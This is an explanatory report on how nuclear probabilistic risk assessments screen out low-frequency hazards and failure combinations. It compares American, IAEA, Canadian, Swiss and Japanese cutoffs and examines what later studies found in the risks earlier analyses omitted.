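The NRC's 2020 guide endorses the 2009 edition, along with a later set of requirements for earthquakes. In May 2024, Jung and colleagues described the 2009 edition as the endorsed one and expected the NRC to endorse the 2022 edition soon. The NRC does not appear to have revised the guide since 2020. An operator relying on the endorsed edition can therefore still use the 10 per cent cap, more than four years after ASME and ANS replaced it.

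### Testing what the software discards

The fire cap applies to compartments that analysts themselves set aside. Nobody adds back the cut sets that the software discards by truncation, because the software never lists them. Engineers instead use the standard's convergence test, lowering the cutoff until a tenfold reduction changes the CDF by less than 5 per cent. The NRC also expects them to choose a cutoff that eliminates no significant accident sequence.

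This test gives a useful limit if the additions keep shrinking at a steady rate. Suppose that the last tenfold reduction added an amount d to the CDF, and that each further reduction would add at most r times as much as the one before, where r is less than 1. Everything still missing then adds up to at most

d × r / (1 − r).

An engineer can estimate r from several runs of the model, which is a reason to look at the whole series and not only the final change.

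The runs cannot show that r will stay the same below the lowest cutoff tried. Epstein and Rauzy give a hypothetical example with a thousand cut sets at 1 in a billion and a million more at 1 in 100 billion. With a cutoff just below 1 in a billion, the total is 1 in a million. Lowering the cutoff tenfold does not change the total, so the model passes the test. Lowering it tenfold again would bring in the million smaller cut sets and raise the total to 11 in a million.

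Real models are less likely to contain such a gap, because their failure probabilities vary and combine in many ways. An engineer can check for one by running the model at one or two lower cutoffs, if the computer can handle the longer list.

The total CDF can also be stable when the CDF for one group of initiating events is not. Suppose a plant has a CDF of 10 in a million, and the last tenfold reduction added 1 per cent, or 1 in 10 million. If the whole addition came from floods, and the flood CDF had been 1 in 10 million before, the estimated flood CDF would have doubled, but the total would still easily pass the test. The NRC asks for a separate CDF for each group of initiating events, so engineers could apply the same test to each group, particularly when a decision depends on one of them.

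The most practical difficulty arises when operators use the model to examine a plant change that makes discarded failure combinations more frequent. For example, a backup pump might normally fail 1 time in 1,000, and the software might have discarded 2,000 failure combinations that include it, each with a frequency of 5 in 10 trillion per year. Together they contribute a negligible 1 in a billion per year. If the operator takes the pump out for maintenance, its chance of being unavailable rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1. Each combination becomes 1,000 times more frequent, and together they contribute 1 in a million per year while the pump is out.

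An engineer who calculated the new risk from the saved list would miss all 2,000 combinations, even though the original model had converged. Rerunning the full model with the pump marked as unavailable would recover them, because each would now have a frequency of 5 in 10 billion. Convergence therefore applies only to the plant as modelled, and engineers need to check it again after a large change. Analysts also need to recheck a screened-out compartment if the operator moves a safety cable into it, because the old rough estimate no longer applies.

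### Reactors without a core damage frequency

These rules use CDF because nearly all operating power reactors are cooled by ordinary water and have solid fuel that can overheat and melt. Companies are also developing reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt. ASME/ANS's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Standard for Advanced Non-Light Water Reactor Nuclear Power Plants* (2021) measures risk by the consequences for people outside the plant, such as radiation doses and health effects, rather than by CDF or LERF. Neither of those measures applies to many of these designs. The standard also has its own section of screening criteria.

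A fixed cutoff of one core-damaging accident per 100 million years would have no clear meaning for such a plant. A percentage cap would be easier to adapt, because analysts could apply it to whatever measure they were using. The NRC's 2022 trial guide for these reactors gives two possible measures: the risk of early death for an average person living within a mile of the site boundary, and the risk of fatal cancer for an average person living within ten miles. A percentage cap on either would limit the omitted harm as well as the number of omitted accidents.

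In that trial guide, the NRC asks analysts to include everything they screened out, from whole hazards to single failures, in their list of the main uncertainties and assumptions. It also asks them to document why they omitted each item and how they confirmed those reasons. A reviewer can use this list to add up any available estimates, but listing the omissions does not limit their total.

These expectations are still provisional. The first trial period ended in May 2024, and in August 2026 the NRC reissued the guide with minimal changes for another trial. According to the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), the guide does not contain final staff positions, and the new trial will last three years after the public comment period.

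### Grouping events instead of dropping them

Analysts can also shorten a long list without losing any of its risk by grouping similar events. The NRC's 2020 guide allows this for initiating events when the plant's systems respond to them in similar ways. For example, breaks in 12 pipes might all drain the same tank and require the same pumps. The analyst adds the frequencies of the 12 breaks and models the accident once.

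If the analysts in the earlier case had put all 150 scenarios into one group before screening, they could not have dropped any of the risk, because the group would have been far above the cutoff of 1 in a million. Even groups of two would have exceeded the cutoff, at 1.6 in a million each.

When the events in a group are not alike, analysts would have to treat every event as if it were the worst one to be safe, which overstates the group's risk. If one of the 12 pipe breaks has a CCDP of 1 in 1,000, the other 11 each have a CCDP of 1 in 100,000, and all are equally frequent, grouping them would overstate their risk almost elevenfold. The analysts would then do better to model the worst break separately and group the other 11. They would model two accidents instead of 12, and all 12 frequencies would remain in the total.

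Grouping, caps and adding back all depend on a good initial list. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.254, *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (March 2026), covers this earlier stage. It deals with how designers and operators find the events that might start an accident, trace the sequences that could follow, and choose the "licensing events" they must analyse to show that a plant is safe. These range from disturbances expected during a plant's life to accidents more severe than those it was designed to withstand.

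The NRC wants applicants to look for these events without predefined lists, "starting with a blank sheet of paper". A standard list written for water-cooled reactors could omit ways a molten-salt reactor might fail, which a fresh search is more likely to find. A fresh search also gives the applicant more say in how accidents are divided into sequences, and a thorough one will usually produce a longer list with many more unlikely sequences. Under a percentage cap, the permitted total does not grow with the length of the list, as it does under a cutoff for each sequence.

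## Nuclear external hazards: a cutoff for each hazard

External hazards start outside the plant's own systems. They include floods, high winds and aircraft crashes. Under the NRC's 2020 guide, analysts may screen out an external hazard if it passes any one of three tests:

- The design meets the criteria for that hazard in the Standard Review Plan, the manual that NRC staff use to review licence applications, in its 1975 version or a later one.
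- The design-basis hazard, meaning the flood, wind or other event that the designers planned for, has a mean frequency below 1 in 100,000 per year, and the CCDP is below 0.1 if it happens.
- The hazard contributes less than 1 in a million per year to CDF.

The analysis for the second and third tests must be demonstrably conservative, meaning it clearly errs on the high side. Analysts also walk around the site to check their assumptions.

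The second test is a shortcut for the third, because 1 in 100,000 multiplied by 0.1 is 1 in a million. *Screening and Prioritization of External Hazards*, a guide from the power industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), treats it as a conservative substitute. But the shortcut can miss events more severe than the design basis. Suppose that floods at or above the design level happen 9 times in a million years. Two thirds of them barely exceed that level and have a CCDP of 0.05, while the rest flow over a wall and have a CCDP of 0.9. The design-basis flood passes the second test, but together the floods contribute a core damage frequency of 3 in a million per year, three times the cutoff in the third test. To address this, EPRI sets a lower threshold for hazards with a "cliff edge", where slightly more severe conditions suddenly cause much more damage.

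The Standard Review Plan test concerns the design and doesn't require an estimate of CDF, so a hazard that passes it has no estimate to include in the total for screened hazards.

The NRC's summary of these criteria includes no cap on the combined risk from screened-out hazards. Nor do the five high-level requirements for external hazards in the 2013 ASME/ANS standard, as the Nuclear Energy Agency lists them. Analysts must identify every hazard that may affect the site, use defined criteria for any preliminary screening and defined numerical criteria for any bounding analysis, confirm each exclusion with a walkdown, and document the results. The 5 per cent cap that ASME and ANS introduced in 2022 applies only where a requirement refers to it, and the NRC still endorses the 2009 edition. For fires, by contrast, analysts add the rough estimates for screened-out compartments back into the total.

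### How large the omitted risk could be

The industry's list of 68 external hazards comes from EPRI and includes about 50 natural hazards, 12 man-made ones and 6 others. If all of them were screened out under the American cutoff of 1 in a million per year, their combined risk could be at most 6.8 in 100,000 per year. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) lists different countries' goals for total core damage frequency. The maximum of 6.8 in 100,000 is below the American goal of 1 in 10,000 per year but nearly seven times the 1 in 100,000 that Canada, China, South Korea and several other countries set for new plants. The Dutch limit is 1 in a million, so a single hazard just below the American cutoff would use up almost all of it.

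The real total should be far lower than the ceiling. Many of the 68 hazards contribute nothing because they cannot happen at a given site or cannot damage anything the plant needs for a safe shutdown. Others are already part of a broader hazard. Analysts keep the most serious hazards for detailed study, so those are not in the screened total. For the remainder, the bounding estimates are higher than the true values, and few are likely to be close to the cutoff.

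Suppose that at a hypothetical site, location rules out 40 of the hazards, analysts study 8 in detail, and they screen out the other 20 using numerical estimates. If those 20 estimates are spread evenly over the four tenfold bands between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in a million, they average about 1.1 in 10 million. The screened total is then about 2.2 in a million per year, or 3 per cent of the ceiling. Analysts could ignore that total without much harm for an older plant with a CDF of 5 in 100,000, but for the AP1000 it would equal the whole reported CDF.

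The ceiling of 6.8 in 100,000 is also uncertain. It assumes that every hazard contributes less than 1 in a million, but nobody has calculated the contribution of hazards screened out on design grounds. The list may also be incomplete, and EPRI advises operators to add any hazards specific to their site.

Climate change could raise many of the omitted risks at once. EPRI describes screening results as a snapshot and recommends revisiting them when climate projections change a hazard's expected frequency or severity. But reviewing hazards one at a time could miss the combined effect. If 20 weather hazards each rose from 4 in 10 million to 8 in 10 million per year, each would still be below the cutoff, and an analyst would drop all 20 again even though their total had doubled from 8 to 16 in a million per year.

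### Criteria in other countries

The IAEA's 2016 guidance on full-scope assessments ties the cutoff to the plant's own risk. As the Nuclear Energy Agency describes it, analysts multiply the frequency of the design-basis hazard by the CCDP and compare the result with α per cent of the CDF from internal events, where α is a parameter of the method. Another criterion uses a bounding estimate of LERF over the full range of severities, which includes the floods that overtop the wall and that the American shortcut omits.

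A percentage limit on each hazard still does not limit their sum. With α set at 1, the 68 hazards could add up to almost 68 per cent of the risk from internal events. For hazards that tend to occur together, the IAEA's limit is 10 per cent of LERF, so ten such groups just under the limit would together nearly equal the plant's entire LERF from internal events. The Nuclear Energy Agency notes that the guidance gives no technical basis for the 10 per cent.

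Canada comes closer to a rule about the total. Under a 2017 standard from the Canadian Standards Association, screening "shall not affect the assessment of risk". Read literally, this covers the combined effect of all the hazards that analysts drop, since many small omissions can affect an assessment as much as one large one. But the standard also lets analysts drop a hazard at an existing reactor if it contributes less than 1 in 10 million per year to the frequency of large releases, whether early or late. Gordon and colleagues report that operators of existing Canadian plants aim for a total of 1 in a million per year. Ten hazards just below the cutoff would add up to almost that target, and it would be hard to argue that leaving them out had not affected the assessment.

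In Switzerland, the cutoff for a bounding estimate is 1 in a billion per year. The total for 68 screened-out hazards is then at most 6.8 in 100 million per year, less than 1 per cent of the Swiss CDF objective for existing plants, 1 in 100,000 per year. A strict enough cutoff can thus limit the total without a separate cap, as long as the list stays short. ASAMPSA_E, a European research project, recommended a cutoff of 1 in 10 million per year, or 1 per cent of the plant's overall risk if that is lower.

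The American and Swiss cutoffs differ by a factor of 1,000, and it is difficult to say which is right because many of the documents do not explain their numbers. The Nuclear Energy Agency lists this among the main weaknesses of current practice. Readers cannot tell whether the people who chose a cutoff were thinking of one omitted hazard or several dozen. EPRI justifies the 1 in a million cutoff on the grounds that the hazard's CDF is negligible compared with the plant's, but this reasoning supports dropping only one hazard.

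The agency also found that almost none of the documents consider uncertainty in screening. The American criteria are a partial exception because they specify mean values. Germany's earthquake standard specifies a median for the design-basis event, but its flood standard does not specify which kind of estimate to use.

The agency explores building physical limits into the estimates as one remedy. Short weather records provide little information about the worst storm in 10,000 years, and statistical curves fitted to them may predict ever higher floods over longer periods. In a demonstration with invented data, the agency constrained such a curve so that the water level was capped at about 3 metres on average. If the plant could withstand more than that, the flood's contribution to risk would be close to zero, and dropping many hazards of this kind would be harmless. The result would depend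 heavily on the limit, and a wrong one could remove a real hazard altogether.

### Why safer reactors have lower cutoffs

The NRC's guide says that analysts should adjust the cutoff for new designs with a much lower risk, such as an internal-events CDF below 1 in a million per year. Otherwise a single omitted hazard could add more risk than all failures inside the plant, as in the earlier AP1000 example.

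The guide gives no formula for the adjustment. Fiely and colleagues, who work for Westinghouse, take the intended share to be 1 per cent. For a reactor with an internal-events CDF of about 1 in a million per year, the cutoff is then 1 in 100 million per year. Under the alternative test, the design-basis hazard must now be rarer than 1 in 10 million per year. EPRI likewise warns that its values suit the reactors operating around 2015 and may need adjusting for newer ones.

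Even with the lower cutoff, the frequencies of 68 screened-out hazards could add up to as much as 6.8 in 10 million per year, almost a third of the AP1000's total core damage frequency. Under the old cutoff, the combined frequency could have been 31 times that total.

If operators treated the NRC's example as a boundary, a reactor with an internal-events CDF of 1.1 in a million would keep the cutoff of 1 in a million, while one with 0.9 in a million would have to use a cutoff about a hundred times lower. A percentage that applied to every plant would avoid this jump.

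### The objection from Westinghouse

Fiely and colleagues argue that the lower cutoff adds a lot of work without making anyone safer. A hazard that operators of older plants dismiss in a few lines can require a long study at a newer plant, even though it is equally frequent at both and the newer plant withstands it at least as well. The Nuclear Energy Agency had already noted that when criteria are tied to a plant's own risk, operators of two plants may screen the same hazard differently.

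Solar storms, one of their examples, have a combined contribution of about 2.1 in 100 million per year, which is about a fiftieth of the old cutoff but twice the new one. Meteorites exceed the new cutoff by a factor of more than six. A super-eruption at Yellowstone, at 1 in 730,000 years, is too frequent to pass the new version of the alternative test, whatever the CCDP. A plant a few hundred miles away could therefore screen it out only by showing that the CCDP was below about 0.7 per cent. Fiely and colleagues think that better frequency estimates for such events would require physical models, because too few have occurred to estimate their frequency by counting them.

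They are probably right that an engineer would learn little about pumps or valves from a better estimate of meteorite strikes. But the estimate is also useful for completing the total, and a crude figure is often good enough for that. The rough estimates for solar storms and meteorites add up to 8.7 in 100 million per year, about 4 per cent of the AP1000's CDF. Analysts could add this to the total without further analysis, as they do for fire compartments. The effort that Fiely and colleagues complain about comes from analysts trying to get each hazard below the cutoff so that they can leave it out.

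They suggest three changes, in no order of preference. One is to set the cutoff at about 1 per cent of the CDF from all hazards, instead of internal events alone. For the AP1000 this gives 2 in 100 million per year. The all-hazards CDF is a more sensible base, since the question is how much the omission matters to the whole, but using it would double the ceiling on the screened total to 1.4 in a million, more than 60 per cent of the plant's CDF. It would also barely help with their own examples, because meteorites would still fail the cutoff and solar storms would still narrowly fail it.

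The base would also include the AP1000's allowance for earthquakes, which makes up 41 per cent of the total. Fiely and colleagues would prefer a cutoff that does not change often, so analysts might keep using the looser value even after a detailed study reduced that allowance.

Another suggestion concerns events that would destroy the reactor however well it was built. Since the conditional core damage probability is 1 for any design, they argue, a more precise estimate of the event's frequency would not help designers, and the event itself would harm people nearby more than the reactor would. They point to the NRC's health objectives, under which reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of prompt death that people near a plant face from other accidents.

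This would be dangerous as a screening rule because it places no limit on frequency. It would remove the events most likely to damage the core when they happen. These events are also the easiest to include, since with a CCDP of 1 an event's contribution to CDF equals its frequency, and nobody needs to model the plant's response. A company choosing a site can build farther from a volcano, even though a designer cannot do anything about a super-eruption. A reactor accident also still matters when the surrounding area is devastated. The tsunami that struck Fukushima destroyed much of the nearby coast, and the release of radioactive material added to the harm.

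The narrowest suggestion is to leave out only events that would certainly destroy the plant and also devastate a much larger area, such as the impact of a meteorite more than 1.5 kilometres across. Fiely and colleagues think current guidelines may already allow this, judging by past peer reviews. The omitted frequency need not be small. If every such impact anywhere on Earth damaged the plant, the contribution would be about 7 in 10 million per year, nearly a third of the AP1000's CDF. The argument for leaving out such impacts is that a damaged reactor would add little to a global catastrophe. That is a reasonable limit on an assessment's scope if analysts state it openly and do not treat the events as negligibly rare.

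The argument is weaker for regional disasters. Fiely and colleagues would apply it to plants within 60 miles of a super-eruption, where they expect the whole area to be destroyed. But people farther away would survive the eruption and could be exposed to radioactive material from the plant. For a plant that close to Yellowstone, the change would leave out 1.4 in a million per year, equal to more than 60 per cent of the AP1000's total. The change also would not solve the meteorite problem because, as Fiely and colleagues acknowledge, the smaller meteorites alone exceed the cutoff.

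A cap would limit the total risk from screened-out hazards, which none of the three suggestions does, and it might also save more work. If the cap were 5 per cent of the AP1000's CDF, it would be 1.1 in 10 million per year. The rough estimates for solar storms and meteorites would together fit under it without further study, although each exceeds the cutoff of 1 in 100 million. That would leave only about 2 in 100 million for all the other hazards, so analysts would have to choose which studies were worth skipping.

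### When two hazards strike together

Hazards can also occur in combination, and a list of 68 contains 68 × 67 / 2 = 2,278 pairs and 50,116 groups of three. If analysts applied a cutoff of 1 in a million per year to each pair, the screened-out pairs could total up to 2.3 in 1,000 per year, which is 23 times the American goal for a plant's entire CDF. Most pairs are far too rare to come near the cutoff, but on a list this long the cutoff itself does little to limit the total.

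EPRI's *Compound and Cascading External Hazards* distinguishes three ways in which hazards combine. One hazard may trigger another, as an earthquake triggers a tsunami. A common cause may produce two hazards, as a storm brings wind and rain. Or two unrelated hazards may overlap in time. This includes a second hazard that strikes while the plant is still recovering from the first, when it can do more damage.

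Two hazards that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. *Assessing Combinations of Hazards in a Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Taekema and Brinkman, 2019) gives the example of a container that falls on a structure during extreme wind. If the structure can bear a load of 100 tonnes, and the container exerts 80 and the wind 30, an analyst could correctly screen out each as a single hazard. But their combined load of 110 tonnes would exceed what the structure can bear.

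The second hazard may also affect people rather than equipment. *Toward Standardizing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures for Combined External Hazards* (Choi, Itoi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chemical release near the site. The release might not harm the reactor by itself, but during another emergency it could keep operators from doing their work or prevent help from reaching the plant.

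### How analysts screen combinations

Taekema and Brinkman first decide which screened-out hazards to bring back. They bring back any hazard that analysts dropped because the design can withstand it, unless it places no load on the plant. They also bring back any hazard dropped because its contribution to CDF was small, since a second hazard might disable the equipment that kept that contribution small. A hazard that is itself rarer than the cutoff can stay out, because a combination can't be more frequent than its rarest member.

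For unrelated hazards A and B, the frequency of B striking while the plant is recovering from A is

F(A) × F(B) × T / 8,760,

where F(A) and F(B) are the yearly frequencies, T is the recovery time in hours and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. If each hazard happens once in 100 years and recovery takes a week, the result is about 1.9 in a million per year. The opposite order adds as much again.

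For related hazards, analysts replace the last two factors with P(B | A), the probability of B given that A has happened. Suppose A has a frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year and B has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year. If they are unrelated and recovery takes a week, the combination has a frequency of about 2 in 10 billion per year. If B only happens as a result of A, the frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year, some 50,000 times higher. An analyst who wrongly treated the two as unrelated would drop the combination under almost any cutoff.

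Analysts may then screen out a combination for any of three reasons:

- The analysis of another event already covers it.
- It affects the main safety systems no more than one of its hazards would alone.
- Its frequency is below the cutoff.

If the analysts are right, the first two add nothing to the screened total because the assessment already counts the damage, and only the third leaves out risk.

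Taekema and Brinkman applied the method to the High Flux Reactor at Petten in the Netherlands. They started with the six hazards that had survived the original screening and added back extreme rain and extreme snow. The eight hazards made 64 ordered pairs, including each hazard followed by itself. The existing analysis already covered the related combinations. For the unrelated ones, they assumed that every combination would damage the core and that recovery would take a week, then compared the frequencies with a cutoff of 1 in a billion per year. Nine combinations needed a closer look. Three involved falling heavy loads, and in these the second hazard did not worsen the outcome. For the other six, they used the CCDP of a large loss-of-coolant accident, which they judged to be more severe, and the results fell below the cutoff.

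They therefore screened out all 64. Even if every pair had been just under the cutoff, the total would have been only 6.4 in 100 million per year. The method does not cap the total, but a strict cutoff and a short list kept it low here. A looser cutoff or a longer list would allow a higher total. The study did not cover groups of three.

A short calculation can show whether unrelated pairs matter together. If the recovery time is the same for every hazard, the combined frequency of all the ordered pairs is the square of the summed hazard frequencies, multiplied by T / 8,760. Take 20 unrelated hazards with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year each and a recovery time of one week. Each of the 400 ordered pairs has a frequency of about 2 in 100 million, well below a cutoff of 1 in a million. Together they come to

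(20 × 0.001)² × 168 / 8,760 ≈ 0.0000077 per year,

or nearly eight times the cutoff. This assumes that every pair damages the core. If an analyst could show that the CCDP was no more than 1 in 100 for any of them, the total would fall to about 8 in 100 million, and there would be little reason to study the pairs one by one.

Related hazards need more work, because each pair has its own conditional probability. Choi and colleagues at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency propose screening combinations in four stages. Analysts first use judgement and operating experience to remove the plainly unimportant combinations. They then estimate how often each remaining combination would happen, assuming that it always damages the core. In the third stage, they consider how one hazard weakens equipment before the next arrives, and in the last, they consider how the whole plant and its operators would respond.

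Choi and colleagues grouped 25 hazards into 16, which reduced the number of pairs from 300 to 120. They kept hazards that might matter only in combination, such as the chemical release. But one of their criteria allows analysts to drop a hard-to-quantify hazard if its frequency is below the CDF target. Gordon and colleagues give Japan's CDF objective as 1 in 10,000 per year. If the criterion refers to this objective, one omitted hazard that always damaged the core could by itself contribute a CDF almost as high as the objective.

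The Japanese procedure is still incomplete. The table of combinations for Japanese sites is preliminary, and Choi and colleagues have worked out only the first stage in detail. They have not yet decided how analysts should use findings from later stages to bring back combinations dropped earlier.

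## What later studies found in the parts left out

The ceiling N × c is the most that the screened-out hazards could add up to. Finding out how much they have added up to in practice requires estimating what earlier analysts left out. The best evidence would come from hazards that analysts dropped under a stated cutoff, but later studies have more often examined hazards that earlier analysts judged small without using a cutoff, or never set out to study. Those cases show how far judgement or a narrow scope can mislead, but they do not directly test a cutoff.

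### Fire in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of American commercial reactors. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT spent three years and about $4 million on it. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

The draft of August 1974 contained no estimate for large electrical fires. Rasmussen's team had considered them and judged the risk small because they thought a fire near important cables was relatively unlikely, firefighting would limit the damage, and the separation between cables would probably prevent a large release of radioactivity. They did not compare the risk with any number.

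In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables and disabled safety systems at two reactors at once. The EPA raised it in its comments on the draft, and the team responded with a calculation, which appears in the NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975). The most dangerous period came when the operators lost, or could have lost, control of the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor. At high pressure, the one pump still running could not have kept the core covered with water. The operators would have had about two hours to find a remedy, and the team estimated the probability that each possible remedy would fail:

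- restarting a steam-driven cooling pump: 0.4
- opening a bypass to increase the flow from the running pump: 0.3
- repairing a separate set of injection pumps: 0.4
- regaining control of the relief valves: 0.06

Multiplied together, these give a probability of about 0.003 that the fire would have melted the core. American reactors had operated for about 200 years in total and had had one such fire, so the team took the frequency of these fires as 1 in 200 per year. The result is

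0.003 × 0.005 ≈ 0.000015 per year,

which the team rounded to 1 in 100,000. That was about 20 per cent of the frequency from all the other causes in the study.

The figure was sensitive to the repair times, most of which the team had to guess. Making several of these times 50 per cent longer raised the frequency to 5 in 100,000, as high as all the other causes combined, while shortening them by a third lowered it to 2 in a million. The team also warned that the calculation modelled one particular fire and might not apply to others.

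The team concluded that the fire did not undermine their results, because an extra 20 per cent was within the study's range of uncertainty. This is a weak defence, because five omissions of that size would double the estimated frequency even though each would be within the range by itself. The same reasoning would also allow larger omissions when the rest of the analysis is less certain.

That uncertainty turned out to be larger than the study had stated. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Policy Statement on Reactor Safety Study and Review* (1979), the NRC accepted the findings of a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis said on the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, in *Nuclear Reactors*, that the group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had "greatly understated the uncertainty". The power industry's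 researchers were more confident, and argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the study's figures were probably too high and, at worst, too low by a factor of less than 4.

### The same two plants in 1990

The Reactor Safety Study based its estimates on two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The NRC studied both again, along with three others, in NUREG-1150. It published a first draft in 1987 and the final version in 1990, after making substantial changes in response to reviewers' comments. This time, the analysis of Surry and Peach Bottom included fires and earthquakes, using methods that Bohn and Lambright (1990) describe. The table gives the mean results in core-damaging accidents per 100,000 years of operation.

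| Cause | Surry | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Failures and errors inside the plant | 4.0 | 0.45 |
| Fire | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Earthquakes, using Livermore's hazard estimates | 12 | 7.7 |
| Earthquakes, using EPRI's hazard estimates | 2.5 | 0.31 |

The fire risk was about a quarter as large as the risk from other failures inside the plant at Surry, but more than four times as large at Peach Bottom. Yet the team's rough estimate after Browns Ferry, 1 in 100,000 per year, was close to the later figure for Surry and half the one for Peach Bottom. The estimated risk from other failures had changed more. In 1975, the two leading kinds of accident at Peach Bottom had a combined frequency of about 3 in 100,000 per year. By 1990, the estimate for all other failures inside the plant was less than a sixth of that. A hazard can therefore go from a minor share of the risk to most of it without becoming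 more frequent.

The comparison is not exact, because American plants had improved their fire protection after Browns Ferry. Without those improvements, the fire estimates for 1990 might have been higher.

The evidence on earthquakes is harder to interpret. Rasmussen's team had made a brief separate estimate and concluded that earthquakes should not add significantly to the risk. In 1990 the result depended on whose estimates of how often strong earthquakes occur were used. With Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's estimates, earthquakes were the largest risk at both plants. With EPRI's estimates, the earthquake risk at Peach Bottom was 25 times lower and smaller than the risk from failures inside the plant. The choice between a mean and a median mattered almost as much. With Livermore's estimates, the mean for Peach Bottom was 7.7 in 100,000 and the median was 0.44 in 100,000.

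In 1991 the NRC asked the operators of all American nuclear plants to look for vulnerabilities to earthquakes, fires, high winds, floods and nearby accidents. About a third of the plants reported a higher core damage frequency from fire than from failures inside the plant, according to a compilation by EPRI. This suggests that Peach Bottom was not a rare exception, and that an assessment that leaves out fire could miss more than half of a plant's risk.

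EPRI warned that readers could misinterpret these results without knowing the assumptions behind each plant's review. The NRC's *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program* (2002) explains that NRC staff checked whether the operators' methods could find weaknesses but did not verify the results. For earthquakes, only 28 of 75 submissions used a PRA. Most of the others tested how strong an earthquake the plant could survive, which does not produce a core damage frequency.

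Analysts had left out fire and earthquakes because they expected the risks to be small, and for fire they had no estimate to compare with a numerical cutoff. This history therefore doesn't show that a cutoff failed. It is better evidence against dropping a hazard on qualitative grounds when its consequences could be severe. Even a crude calculation, like the one the team made after Browns Ferry, would have shown that fire should be included in the total.

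### Accidents at two reactors at once

NUREG-1150 also left out accidents that damage several reactors on one site, because they were outside its scope and not because anyone had found them to be rare. A 1983 PRA of the planned two-reactor plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, had considered them, but few other PRAs did until three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011.

*NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) reports results for an American site with two nearly identical reactors. Each reactor has a core damage frequency of 12.5 in 100,000 per year from all hazards. Accidents that damage both cores have a frequency of 1.3 in 100,000 per year, about a tenth of the frequency for each reactor.

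The 1.3 in 100,000 is already part of the figure for each reactor. Adding the two reactors' figures gives 25 in 100,000, but this counts every double accident twice. The frequency of damage to at least one core is

12.5 + 12.5 − 1.3 = 23.7 in 100,000 per year.

An assessment of a single reactor therefore includes these accidents in its core damage frequency, but it does not show that roughly one accident in ten would also damage the reactor next door and could release far more radioactive material.

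Cooper and Kuritzky give the frequency of double accidents for 18 groups of events, so readers can see how much a cutoff would have removed from a real set of results. The NRC did not apply a cutoff to these results. The five causes in the table are loss of outside power, loss of cooling water for plant equipment, fire, earthquakes and wind.

| Partition | Cutoff per year | Groups below the cutoff | Their total per year | Share of all double accidents |
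|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 published groups | 1 in a million | 13 | 3.2 in a million | 24% |
| 18 published groups | 1 in 10 million | 6 | 0.25 in a million | 2% |
| 5 causes | 1 in a million | 2 | 1.1 in a million | 8% |

With the higher cutoff and the published groups, the omitted frequency is about a quarter of the 13 in a million that N × c would allow, but still nearly a quarter of the total. Combining the groups by cause would have reduced the omitted share to 8 per cent, mainly because five of the eight earthquake classes are below the cutoff separately, but all earthquakes together are well above it. A cutoff ten times lower would have removed very little.

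A cutoff on how often the initiating events occur would have done worse. Earthquakes with ground accelerations above 0.9 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, happen about 6.4 times in a million years at this site. An analyst who ignored any hazard rarer than 1 in 100,000 per year could drop all of them, but they account for 31 per cent of the double accidents. Fires in areas the two reactors share happen about once in 29 years but account for only 0.2 per cent. The American test for external hazards avoids this mistake by also requiring a CCDP below 0.1.

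These figures are probably somewhat high. Cooper and Kuritzky often assumed that if an earthquake broke a component at one reactor, it would also break the matching component at the other. They checked this assumption and thought it had not raised the results by much. The figures also describe the plant in 2012, before the operator added portable emergency equipment and better pump seals.

### A hazard that proved negligible

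Analysts sometimes return to a hazard and find that it adds almost nothing to the risk. *Application of Fire PSA in Defining System Reliability Criteria* (Maturana, Bruno and Martins, 2018) describes a small Brazilian reactor that was still being designed. The designers had listed aircraft crashes among the initiating events that might matter, then calculated their frequency as 1.25 in 100 million per year. Even if every crash damaged the core, this would be less than 0.01 per cent of the plant's core damage frequency of 2.2 in 10,000.

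The share from aircraft crashes is small partly because the total is inflated. Three quarters of the total comes from fire, for which the designers made pessimistic assumptions because they did not yet know where many of the cables would run or how well the fire protection would work. But even without fire, aircraft crashes would make up only about 0.02 per cent of the total, so the designers could safely ignore them.

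This is closer to direct evidence about screening than the history of fire, because the designers had a numerical estimate before they set the hazard aside, but it covers only one hazard at one plant. Maturana and colleagues also list earthquakes, tornadoes and external floods as contributing little, but give no frequencies for them. If each were as rare as an aircraft crash, the four hazards together would contribute only 5 in 100 million per year. The American results are a reason to estimate the earthquake contribution separately before assuming that.

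### How pessimistic estimates distort the total

Large later estimates do not always mean that earlier analysts missed a large risk. Saunders and Burns (2014), in *Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models*, argue that fire assessments in particular tend to be too pessimistic. They took the fire PRAs of three American plants and changed ten assumptions, first separately and then together. The separate changes had very different effects from plant to plant:

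| Assumption changed | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical cabinet fires release less heat | −69% | −72% | −34% |
| Different cabinets have different fire risks | −65% | −8% | −12% |
| Staff stop fires from growing | −64% | −1% | −4% |
| Operators make no more errors than in other accidents | −46% | −13% | −13% |
| Newer data on how often fires start | −21% | −25% | −21% |

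Together, the ten changes lowered the core damage frequency from fire by up to about a factor of ten. If the ten reductions at Plant 1 had been independent, its frequency would have fallen by a factor of more than 150. It fell much less, presumably because several of the changes affect the same fires. An analyst who corrects pessimistic assumptions one at a time and multiplies the reductions can therefore get a frequency that is far too low.

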